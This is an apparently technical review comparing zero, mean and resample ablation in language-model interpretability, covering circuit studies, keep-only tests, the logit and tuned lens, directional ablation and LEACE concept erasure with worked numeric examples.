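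That may be right, but zero ablation is least informative for these heads. One universal head in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to the start token, and zeroing it lowered the coding score by 47.0 points. TransformerLens' account of resting heads implies that a head that stays on the start token adds nearly the same vector every time. Removing such a head could therefore cause widespread damage even if it supplies little information about the text, and it would be universal in the sense that every task needs that nearly constant vector.

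### Large groups with similar scores under zero and the mean

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero ablation with mean ablation and finds that they largely agree. It removes circuits, which are sets of components that researchers believe are responsible for a task. Its circuits typically contain tens of heads and MLP layers, or hundreds to thousands of individual neurons. The experiments cover five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions.

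The study selected the circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate how much a component's activation matters without ablating every component separately. It then removed each task's circuit and measured the accuracy on each task, for 180 combinations of model and tasks. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 at the main setting with both selection methods. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

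The table compares two scores that the study calculates from these drops. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when a circuit is removed than when a random group of the same size and composition is removed, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when other tasks' circuits are removed.

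| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The study's main conclusions are the same with zero and mean ablation. Circuits of heads and MLP layers matter about as much for other tasks as for their own, whereas circuits of neurons are more specific. Individual results can change more: for neurons selected by EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap was 19.9 points with zero and 32.2 with the mean, so zero made these neurons look considerably less specialized.

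This is good evidence that zero can be an adequate choice for comparing large circuits, but it is weaker evidence about single heads. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits contained about 20 or more of the 26 MLP layers, and removing that much of a model would probably break it whatever the replacement value. A high correlation can then come from the difference between combinations where the model breaks and those where it still works.

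When necessity is measured, the random control group gets the same replacement value as the circuit, so the subtraction removes any general damage that zeros cause to both. An experiment that zeroes one head and compares the result only with the intact model does not correct for this damage.

### One mean for every unit

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest correlations between zero and mean ablation. The paper tests seven language models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

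Their units were single coordinates of the residual stream at the output of a layer. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation size best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They zeroed these units and measured accuracy on the other half. Then they repeated the experiment with mean ablation.

The accuracy drops from the two ablations had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that the mean activation was close to zero in the five models with high correlations, roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in magnitude, but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2.

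By their description, Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged the activations of all units in all layers, at the last token of the grammatical sentences, and inserted this single mean into every selected unit instead of using each unit's own mean. In five models the mean was so close to zero that the second experiment almost repeated the first, so a correlation near 1 was bound to follow.

An average taken across several units can be near zero even when each unit's own average is far from zero. If one unit is always 50 and another is always −50, their shared average is 0, but setting them to 0 changes each by 50. The two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B have opposite signs, so they would also partly cancel in such an average. The experiment therefore can't show whether zero matches each unit's own mean.

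GPT-2's nonzero average may come from its use of LayerNorm, which lets the average over coordinates drift without affecting the model's predictions.

A control with randomly chosen units shows that the common mean can do more harm than zero. These are average drops in accuracy over all seven models, in percentage points:

| Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
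| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Common mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The selected units look about equally important whether they are replaced with zero or the common mean, but the damage from ablating random units more than triples with the common mean. In the five models where this mean is practically zero, the random result should hardly have changed. If so, nearly all of the increase came from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, whose increases would total about 29 points. An average can still be a bad replacement value for a particular unit.

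The advantage of zeroing units over setting them to the common mean also depended on how many units the experimenters removed. When they zeroed 5% of the units instead of 1%, the drop was 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units they chose.

### Separating groups and measuring information

Zero ablation separated the selected units from the random ones more clearly than ablation with the common mean did, and some researchers treat such separation as a reason to use zero. Park and colleagues, who zeroed heads in reasoning models, defend their choice partly by saying that mean ablation separated their groups of heads poorly. They also say they interpret zero only as complete removal of a head.

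The second part of this defence is sound as long as the researcher doesn't use the drop to infer what information the head supplies to the intact model.

The argument from separation is weaker, because two groups of heads can differ in their average outputs as well as in the information they carry about the input. If one group has large average outputs and the other has averages near zero, but both vary equally with the text, zero ablation will separate them clearly and mean ablation won't. The separation then reflects a real difference in average output, but not in what the heads compute about the input. Mean ablation could also separate groups poorly because it misses something, such as a signal that stays constant on all the test prompts.

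A single neuron can also be set to the value it takes most often, which is zero for a ReLU neuron that is usually off and about 3 for a neuron that is usually near 3. This value isn't guaranteed to be neutral either, since later layers may respond strongly to it.

### Real activations that do more harm than zero

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found layers where resampling does more damage than zero ablation, even though it inserts real activations. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token of a prompt, either with zero or with the same layer's output on another prompt. They call the second operation a swap. They chose the other prompt from the ten most similar in the model's confidence and in how much each layer contributed to the answer.

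They measured the gap in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. Their score is the average squared change in this gap, divided by twice the variance of the gap across prompts. Twice the variance is the average squared difference in the gap between two unrelated prompts, so a score of 1 means the intervention changes the gap as much as replacing the prompt with an unrelated one would.

On 500 prompts about facts, swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer gave a score of 0.181, while zeroing it gave about 0.078. The layer ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers in Guo and colleagues' ranking, but ninth in a ranking by zero ablation. In one example, inserting the activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" while the model processed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" moved the right answer, Yahoo, from first to 95th among the predicted tokens.

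A further experiment suggests why. When the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (the kind of fact requested, such as ownership or location), swapping the first MLP layer's output gave a score of 0.214. The score was still 0.172 when the prompts had the same subject, but it fell to 0.081 when they had the same relation. This layer's output at the last token therefore seems to carry information about the relation that later layers use. A swap often replaces it with information about the wrong relation, which then affects the later layers' output.

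Li and Janson would count this as spoofing by an ordinary value. Guo and colleagues instead conclude from the same result that zero ablation underrates a layer that carries important content. The two views are compatible, since a swap can do so much damage only if later layers use the layer's content. But the score from a swap includes the harm done by wrong information, so it doesn't measure what the model loses when the information is missing.

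In some other layers, zeroing the output has a larger effect than swapping it. The difference was large for the first attention layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and some late MLP layers in GPT-2 small were also more sensitive to zeroing or about equally sensitive to both. Swapping in real activations can also push a model out of its normal range. On artificial prompts that repeat a sequence, swapping the first MLP layer's output in GPT-2 small gave a score above 1, and in one example the correct token fell from first place to 3,408th.

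### Whether |μ|/σ explains the disagreements

The ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ gives a simple prediction about when zero and the mean should agree. Suppose that a later layer reads a component along a single direction, that its response is linear, and that damage is the squared change in the response. The cost of each replacement is then the squared displacement along that direction, which as before is $\sigma^2$ for the mean, $2\sigma^2$ for resampling and $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ for zero. Here are three invented components:

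| Component | Average | Spread | Cost of zero | Cost of resampling | Cost of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 17 | 32 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 9.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both rank A as most important and give it almost the same score. Their results differ for B and C, because zero ablation scores C far above B even though C hardly varies with the input. The two methods will therefore tend to give similar results when a researcher removes only the components with the strongest content, but their results will differ more when the researcher ranks all the components.

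This broadly fits the experiments. The circuits that scored similarly under zero and mean ablation were made up of components that other methods had already identified as important. Li and Janson scored every head and MLP layer, including many that probably contribute little to the task, and found that zero ablation changed the ranking considerably.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best possible constant if the model responds linearly to a component and the loss is squared distance. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance when the changes are small, so the mean and optimal gaps in their experiment should have been similar, but the mean gap was on average almost twelve times larger. The resampling gap should have been about twice the mean gap, but it was only 1.38 times as large. Later layers clearly don't respond to these components in a nearly linear way, and the ratio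 can't account for the sizes of the gaps.

Guo and colleagues work out a similar theory for their two interventions. They split a component's output into content, which varies with the prompt, and a constant part, plus some smaller terms. Write $C$ for the average squared effect of the content on the logit gap and $N$ for the squared effect of the constant. If the smaller terms are negligible, then

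$$\text{swap score} = \frac{C}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \text{zero score} = \frac{C + N}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the logit gap. A swap has a cost of $2C$ before the division because it removes one prompt's content and adds another's. Zero removes the content and the constant once each. So zero has the higher score exactly when $N$ is larger than $C$, which in this theory means that $|\mu|$ exceeds $\sigma$ along the direction that matters for the answer.

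Comparing the two scores therefore indirectly tests whether the ratio is above or below 1. By this test, the constant part would dominate in Qwen2.5-1.5B's first attention layer, and the content would dominate in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer. But the formulas also imply that a swap can score at most twice as high as zero ablation. In GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the swap scored 2.31 times as high, which could be a chance deviation from 2. In Qwen2.5-1.5B's first MLP layer, it scored 5.37 times as high. The simple theory can't produce that value, so either the smaller terms matter there or later layers respond in a strongly nonlinear way.

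Guo and colleagues checked their formulas on artificial data built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the predicted scores were close to the measured ones. The content was larger than the constant in all of these cases. In the one sweep for which they list both quantities, the constant was at most about 0.4 times the content's spread. They leave for later work the case where the constant dominates, which is where zero ablation should be most misleading.

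Sun and colleagues made the most direct measurements of the ratio in this comparison, recording both the ratio and the damage for massive activations. These experiments provide no comparable record for ordinary heads and neurons. Li and Janson and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* report the damage from each kind of ablation but not the average and spread of each component, and the common mean that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used doesn't describe individual units. A direct test would measure the ratio for every head in a model, along the directions that later layers read, and check whether it predicts how much more damage zero ablation does than mean ablation. The test would need averages over both ordinary text and the task's own prompts, because a head can be nearly constant on one and vary on the other.

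## Experiments that keep part of the model and zero the rest

Most experiments on heads and neurons are knock-out tests, which remove a chosen part and leave the rest of the model running. In a keep-only test, the experimenter instead keeps a chosen set of components, replaces everything else, and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Researchers use keep-only tests to argue that a circuit is sufficient for a task, whereas a knock-out test shows at most that the task depends on the circuit.

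The replacement value matters more in a keep-only test because it goes into nearly the whole model. Suppose the experimenter zeroes $N$ components, and along some direction that matters for the answer each has an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If their deviations are independent, the sum of the $N$ outputs has an average of $N\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}\sigma$, so the ratio for the sum is

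$$\frac{|N\mu|}{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}.$$

If a component's average is only 0.1 times its standard deviation, zero is close to that average. For the sum of 100 such components the ratio is 1, and for 10,000 it is 10. The ratio grows more slowly if averages of opposite sign cancel or if the deviations are positively correlated. Still, averages that are too small to matter when one head is zeroed can add up to a large constant when hundreds of components are zeroed together.

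The distortion can also work in the kept part's favour, because the removed components include some that were pushing the model towards other answers.

### Opposing contributions to a prediction

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two tests. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small but no bias terms, and counted each MLP neuron and each of the 64 channels in every attention head as a separate component, 46,080 in total. A component's contribution to a prediction is its direct effect on the predicted token's logit. Oskin identified the components that contribute most, then replaced them and kept the rest in one test, and did the reverse in the other.

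| Replacement | Knock-out: prediction changed | Keep-only: prediction survived |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

In the knock-out test, the results for the three replacement values are within seven percentage points of each other. In the keep-only test, the same components appear eleven times as successful when the rest of the model is set to zero as when it is set to resampled values.

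Oskin's explanation is that much of what a model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it predicts there. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes these negative contributions, so the token's logit can be higher than in the intact model. A made-up example with five components shows how this could affect one test and not the other. Each number is a contribution to the correct token's logit, and the strongest competing token has a logit of 2.5 throughout.

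| Component | On this input | Average over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A (in the circuit) | +5 | +1 |
| B (in the circuit) | +3 | +0.5 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 |
| D | −4 | −3.5 |
| E | −3 | −3 |

The correct token's logit is 3 in the intact model, so it wins. Ablating A and B lowers the logit to −5 with zeros and −3.5 with means, and the token loses in both cases. Keeping only A and B gives a logit of 8 with zeros, far above the intact value, but 2 with means, just below the rival token's logit. Zero ablation makes the circuit look sufficient because it removes D and E.

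This explanation needs refining for Oskin's model. In the median case, the contributions against the predicted token total twenty times the net contribution. For example, if the net is 10, the negative contributions sum to −200 and the positive ones to 210. Oskin's usual circuit is the smallest set of top contributors that reaches 90% of the net, or 9 in this example. The remaining components contribute 201 in favour of the token and 200 against it, so zeroing them removes slightly more support than opposition.

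Zeroing removes the risk of upsetting this balance. If resampling weakens the remaining support by 5% and leaves the opposition unchanged, the two sums net to about −9, which cancels everything the circuit contributes. Zeroing sets both sums to 0, so nothing remains that could outweigh a small circuit. It also removes support for rival tokens. Oskin found that the runner-up typically receives 63% to 84% of the winner's net contribution, depending on the model. Resampling instead adds support for whatever token followed in another text.

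These sums don't account for the surviving components recomputing their outputs. In Oskin's knock-out tests, removing a set lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the set's summed contributions. Oskin also traced which earlier components feed the top contributors and kept larger and larger parts of that graph. The share of predictions preserved peaked before the largest set and then fell, which also suggests that keeping extra components can hurt.

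### Eight components that suffice

Oskin calls zero the most flattering replacement but uses it in the paper's main keep-only experiment, which searches for a small set of components that still produces the same token when all the others at that position are set to zero. The search starts from components whose removal changes the prediction. It adds the earlier components that drive them until the set produces the token again, then removes every component that isn't needed. The median set had eight components. Eight randomly chosen components reproduced the token on none of the 115 predictions tested, and the eight largest contributors did so on 7%.

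The random control shows that the zeros alone don't produce these answers. Oskin excluded the 12% of the original sample where the model gave the same token with only the token's embedding kept at the position. The sets also depend on context. When Oskin kept a set at a position in another text where the intact model predicts a different token, the original token appeared only 7% of the time.

Oskin also argues that the small sizes don't depend on zeroing. A related search replaced the zeros with an estimate of each layer's output, computed by a fixed linear map of the incoming stream. Oskin again excluded the predictions that needed no components, here the quarter that the map alone got right. The median set had 18 components with the map and 16 with zeros. This answers the objection that the sets are small only because most of the position is zeroed. It doesn't show that they would stay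 small under mean or resample ablation, because the map's output depends on the current input.

During the search, all other positions run normally, so the kept attention channels read ordinary vectors from earlier tokens. The claim that eight components suffice therefore applies only to one position in an otherwise intact run.

### Why a zeroed model may need more components

In an earlier experiment, zero ablation was harsher than mean ablation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, tried to cut GPT-2 small down to a model that performs a single task. Their algorithm ablates each component in turn, from the last layer to the first. If this raises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions by less than a threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the component, leaving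 nothing in its place under zero ablation and a constant vector under mean ablation.

At the same threshold, the zeroed models generally kept more components. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, zeroing could remove up to about 20% of the parameters, excluding embeddings, before accuracy quickly fell to zero. When mean activations replaced the removed components instead, a model 33% smaller got every test prompt right with only two attention heads and all of its MLPs. Results with zeroing also varied more between runs.

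García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to zeroing, which they say gives later components off-distribution inputs. The algorithm would make the problem worse, because it evaluates each removal with all the earlier ones still in place.

The two studies can both be right, partly because they score the result differently. Oskin checks whether the same token still comes first, while García-Carrasco and colleagues' algorithm penalizes any change in the probabilities. In the five-component example, suppose the correct token and its rival are the only two options. The intact model gives the correct token a probability of 62%. Keeping only A and B raises this to 99.6% if the other three components are set to zero, and lowers it to 38% if they are set to their means. Zeros therefore do better by Oskin's criterion, because the correct token still comes first. Means do better by the other criterion,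 because the KL divergence from the intact model is 0.12, compared with 1.42 for zeros.

Scoring can't explain everything, since accuracy also collapsed in the zeroed acronym models. García-Carrasco and colleagues also set a harder test by looking for one set of components that works on every prompt and removing the others at every position. Oskin's search finds a separate set for each prediction and leaves the other positions alone.

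Their means also helped the reduced models somewhat, because they were computed from the task's own prompts, which were all built from one template. In the acronym task, earlier research had found that heads outside the main circuit pass on information about position. If that information is the same on every prompt, the means preserve it and the algorithm can remove those heads, but zeros erase it, so the algorithm has to keep them.

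A zeroed model can also score well without retaining the ability being tested. In another task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any later year counts as correct. When the algorithm could also zero MLPs, accuracy jumped to 100% when about half the model was left, and again when almost nothing was left. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that accuracy doesn't track what the model has retained, since a model that always answers 99 would be right on every prompt.

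### When the replacement value decides what counts as the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how much such choices affect faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. For indirect object identification, the usual score is the ablated model's logit gap between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the intact model's gap. The researchers who discovered GPT-2 small's circuit for this task had reported 87% when they mean-ablated everything outside it.

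Miller and colleagues found lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Scores also fell when they ablated the other components at every position instead of only at the positions where the circuit leaves them out, and rose when they ablated single connections between components instead of whole outputs. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. They didn't include zero in this comparison, so it shows that the choice of replacement value affects the score, but not how zero ranks against the other values.

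Miller and colleagues did use zero ablation in an experiment where they knew the correct answer in advance. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One such model computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. A second-layer head in this model uses its connection from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so a resampled value carries the same information and the model still works. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

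An earlier benchmark tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but it treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the algorithms to work on connections and treated the resampling circuit as correct, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task by itself, and that a researcher also has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

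The replacement value also affects which search method looks best. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component so that keeping only the highest-scoring ones preserves the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes. The paper compares this method with several others, mainly using counterfactual ablation for everything outside the circuit, and then repeats the training and testing with zeros.

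Arora and colleagues' own method performed well under both counterfactual and zero ablation. Gradient methods that were strong under counterfactual ablation did much worse under zero ablation, where AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients. They don't explain the change, but it may be partly because linear estimates usually get worse for larger changes in activation. The simplest gradient methods estimate an ablation's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation, and zeroing removes the whole activation, including its average. Arora and colleagues' search for neurons identified in earlier research also became less consistent between tasks under zero ablation.

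The baseline score also depends on the type of ablation. One of Arora and colleagues' measures is how often the correct answer gets a higher logit than the answer to the matched prompt. When no components are kept, this accuracy is 0 under counterfactual ablation, because the model processes the matched prompt and prefers its answer. It is about 0.5 under zero ablation, because the model has no information about either prompt. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a much stronger result under counterfactual ablation, where the kept components have to overcome support for the wrong answer, than under zero ablation, where the model starts with no preference. Arora and colleagues rescale the affected scores so that chance counts as 0.

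Similar mismatches occur outside transformers. *FlyHack* (2026) tests estimates of how much each connection matters in a vision model constrained by a map of biological neural connections. In one setting, estimates designed for zero ablation had an agreement score of 0.279 with the measured effects of counterfactual replacement, while estimates designed for counterfactual replacement scored 0.813. Both kinds of estimate still ranked the most important connections highly, so the mismatch was mainly in the sizes of the effects.

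### The logit lens as a keep-only test

The logit lens keeps the first layers of a model and zeroes the output of all the later ones. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $F_{j}(h_{j})$ for what layer $j$ adds to it, and $W_U$ for the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. The full model and the lens compute

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{j \ge \ell} F_j(h_j)\Big] W_U, \qquad \text{lens} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

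Oskin's test with nothing kept is the same operation at a single position, applied before the first layer.

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers its top prediction was often the current token instead of a plausible next one. One possible reason is that the network relies on the later layers' average output as a bias term. They also suggest that the middle layers may represent information in different directions from those $W_U$ reads.

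Belrose and colleagues also measured a kind of error that missing information need not cause. Suppose half of all texts continue with "yes" and half with "no". A predictor that can't tell them apart can give each word 50%, and its average prediction is still correct. The researchers averaged the lens's predictions over many positions and compared the result with the full model's average prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between these averages was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts them. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model differed from those of one about 75 times its size by 0.0068 bits.

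The measurement kept GPT-Neo's last layer because the lens works even worse on this model without it, so the 4 to 5 bits come from skipping only the layers in between. This is strong evidence that zeroing those layers does more than delete information, but it doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible.

Belrose and colleagues' first repair replaces the zero with a learned constant $b_\ell$:

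$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + b_\ell]\, W_U.$$

They train it to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final predictions, so it corresponds to Li and Janson's optimal constant, applied to the summed output of all the later layers. It addresses the missing average. The second repair adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to translate between the two sets of directions, which gives the tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\, W_U.$$

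The tuned lens computes $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, which equals $h_\ell + (A_\ell - I)h_\ell + b_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It therefore replaces the later layers' output with $(A_\ell - I)h_\ell + b_\ell$. Unlike a constant, this replacement depends on the input through the matrix $A_\ell$, so it isn't a total ablation and can restore part of what the later layers would have computed.

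The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity on every model family tested. But the tuned lens adds both a learned linear map and a learned constant, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the constant or all of the logit lens's errors to using zero.

These results date from 2023. Oskin's 2026 measurements suggest that the change of directions matters a lot. In the model without biases, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds. When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the map's estimate, the model still predicted the same token a median of 92% of the time. Much of what the logit lens sets to zero is therefore a predictable transformation of the stream. Oskin didn't repeat the bias measurement, and the results come from a small model, so they don't show how much a constant alone would repair in GPT-Neo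 or in newer models.

### Could the kept part do it from scratch?

One defence of zero in a keep-only test is that it tests whether the kept part of the model could produce the behaviour from scratch. Replacing the rest with its mean activations over the task's own prompts gives the kept part help that this test should exclude. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about indirect object identification. They recommend zero if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and the mean if it should only choose between the names.

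This is a good reason not to use a mean over the task's prompts for that purpose, but a weaker reason to use zero. Zeroing removes the signal that a name comes next, but it also removes constants that have nothing to do with names, such as the nearly fixed vector that a head adds when it attends mostly to the start token. If the kept part then fails, it may be unable to choose a name, or it may only be missing a vector that is present in every text. A mean over ordinary text would remove most of the task's signal and keep those constants. Which starting point is fairer depends on whether the constants count as part of the behaviour.

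Biases make the starting point arbitrary in another way, because the kept part starts from a different residual stream depending on whether someone has folded the value biases. With hundreds of zeroed heads, these differences add up. A researcher who claims that a circuit works from scratch has to say which biases stayed in the model. Oskin's model avoids this problem because it has no biases, though its components can still have large average outputs.

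Even without biases, normalization can make the kept part look stronger than it is, because a smaller final scale widens every gap between logits. Suppose the right token leads every rival by 3 in the full model, and the kept part supplies only 0.02 of that lead, less than 1%. If the final vector is 50 times shorter without the other components, rescaling turns the lead of 0.02 into 1. Freezing the final scale keeps the lead at 0.02, but the right token still comes first, so the kept part passes a test that checks only the top token. An experimenter has to measure the lead at the frozen scale to see how weak the kept part is.

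Random controls give some protection, since a random set of components rarely ranks the right token above every other token in the vocabulary. They give less protection when a search has chosen the set from tens of thousands of components by checking for that token. Oskin acknowledges that because the search uses the answer at every step, it shows only that a sufficient set exists.

Zero ablation fits best when researchers want the reduced network itself, as when García-Carrasco and colleagues tried to build a smaller model. Even then, they can instead replace each deleted head with a constant vector and sum the vectors in each layer into a single bias, which takes up almost no space. On the acronym task, this allowed a much smaller model to work.

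## Setting a residual direction or a sparse feature to zero

Sometimes researchers want to remove a concept instead of a component. Many heads and neurons may write information about sentiment, for instance, but if they all write it along one direction of the residual stream, an experimenter can remove it there. For a direction $v$ of length one, directional ablation replaces the stream vector $x$ with

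$$x' = x - v(v^\top x).$$

This sets the coordinate $v^\top x$ to 0. A variant subtracts only the coordinate's deviation from its average:

$$x' = x - v v^\top (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average stream vector. The coordinate then equals $v^\top \mu$ on every input. Both versions make the coordinate constant and leave everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, so they delete the same information. Their results differ only by the fixed vector $v(v^\top \mu)$. Li and Janson count a direction as a component, so their result applies here too: some constant gives the smallest loss gap, and it need not be zero.

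Belrose and colleagues used the mean-preserving version to find the directions that most affect the tuned lens, because a probe may use a coordinate that is always far above zero as an implicit bias. This is much like Nanda's example of the head that always writes 100.

Recent papers still use plain projection. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent factual statements, applies it at every layer and token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies it at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise write the component back. It describes the later layers as reading "zero signal" along the direction. The component they read is 0, but whether they respond as if the signal were missing depends on the values they normally receive.

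### Two classes along one direction

In a constructed example, negative and positive reviews are equally common, and their coordinates along $v$ are centred at 5 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 7. A later layer treats any coordinate below a threshold of 7 as negative. A typical negative review is 2 below the threshold, but directional ablation sets every review's coordinate to 0, which is 7 below it. The later layer therefore responds to all reviews as if they were extremely negative. The mean-preserving version sets every coordinate to 7, exactly on the threshold.

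The variance of the coordinate is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 4 from the distance between the classes. By the displacement identity, the mean squared displacement is 5 when the coordinate is set to its mean and $5 + 7^2 = 54$ when it is set to zero.

The mean isn't a common value here either, since it lies between the two classes. If both classes are normally distributed, about 6% of reviews have a coordinate within 0.5 of the mean, and fewer than two in a million have one within 0.5 of zero. If the classes were centred at −2 and 2 instead, the two versions of the ablation would be identical.

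### What a random direction controls for

Researchers usually check a directional ablation by also removing random directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) projected a sentiment axis out of the residual stream of three language models and measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative film reviews. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points, while removing the sentiment axis lowered it by at least 12 times the standard deviation of the random drops.

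This shows that the axis matters more than an arbitrary direction, but not that all of the drop comes from lost information. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on the intact model's activations, so its threshold did not adjust to the ablation. If the reviews' average coordinate moves from 7 to 0, every review's score shifts by the same amount, and the classifier may put nearly all of them in one class even if other directions still encode the sentiment.

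Zeroing a random direction is a poor control for zeroing a chosen one because it hardly moves the average activation $\mu$. In $d$ dimensions, the component of $\mu$ along a random direction typically has size $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is only 1 if $\mu$ has length 64 and the model has 4,096 dimensions. The component along a chosen direction may be a large part of $\mu$. A better control would set the component along the chosen direction to its mean instead of zero.

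The choice between zero and the mean also affects how to interpret older results on sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a sentiment direction reduced a model's accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 62%, a loss of 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas accounted for nearly half of this loss. Their general definition of ablation allows either zeros or means, and Li and Janson list the study among those that use means. If Li and Janson are right, the ablation preserved the average activation along the direction, so a shift in that average can't explain the drop.

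### LEACE: erasing a concept with the smallest change

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest edit to a set of vectors that prevents every linear classifier from recognizing a concept. It starts from the theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear classifier computes scores $Wx + b$, and losses such as cross-entropy are convex functions of those scores, so the average loss on a class is at least the loss at that class's mean vector. If all the class means are equal, the classifier gives the same scores at each of them, so its overall loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

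For two classes, this determines which direction must be removed. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means. After a projection $P$, the difference becomes $P\delta$, which must be zero. A projection that removes only one dimension must therefore remove the direction of $\delta$. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes this point when explaining why differences of means work well as concept directions.

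The general formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{c}\, W (x - \mu).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rescaling and rotating the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P_c$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^+$ undoes the whitening. LEACE thus takes the deviation of $x$ from the mean, finds the part that correlates with the concept, and subtracts that part from $x$.

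If there are two classes and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}.$$

Mean-preserving projection has the same form without the two factors $\Sigma^{-1}$. Both methods move each vector along $\delta$, but LEACE also uses the other coordinates to decide how far. In the review example, suppose the spread of 1 comes from some noise $n$ that also appears, unchanged, in a second coordinate. LEACE can then separate the noise from the sentiment:

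| Edit | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 + n$ | $9 + n$ | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Set to the mean | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| LEACE | $7 + n$ | $7 + n$ | 4 |

LEACE makes the coordinate's average the same for every class, but the coordinate still varies, so LEACE is not a total ablation of it in Li and Janson's sense.

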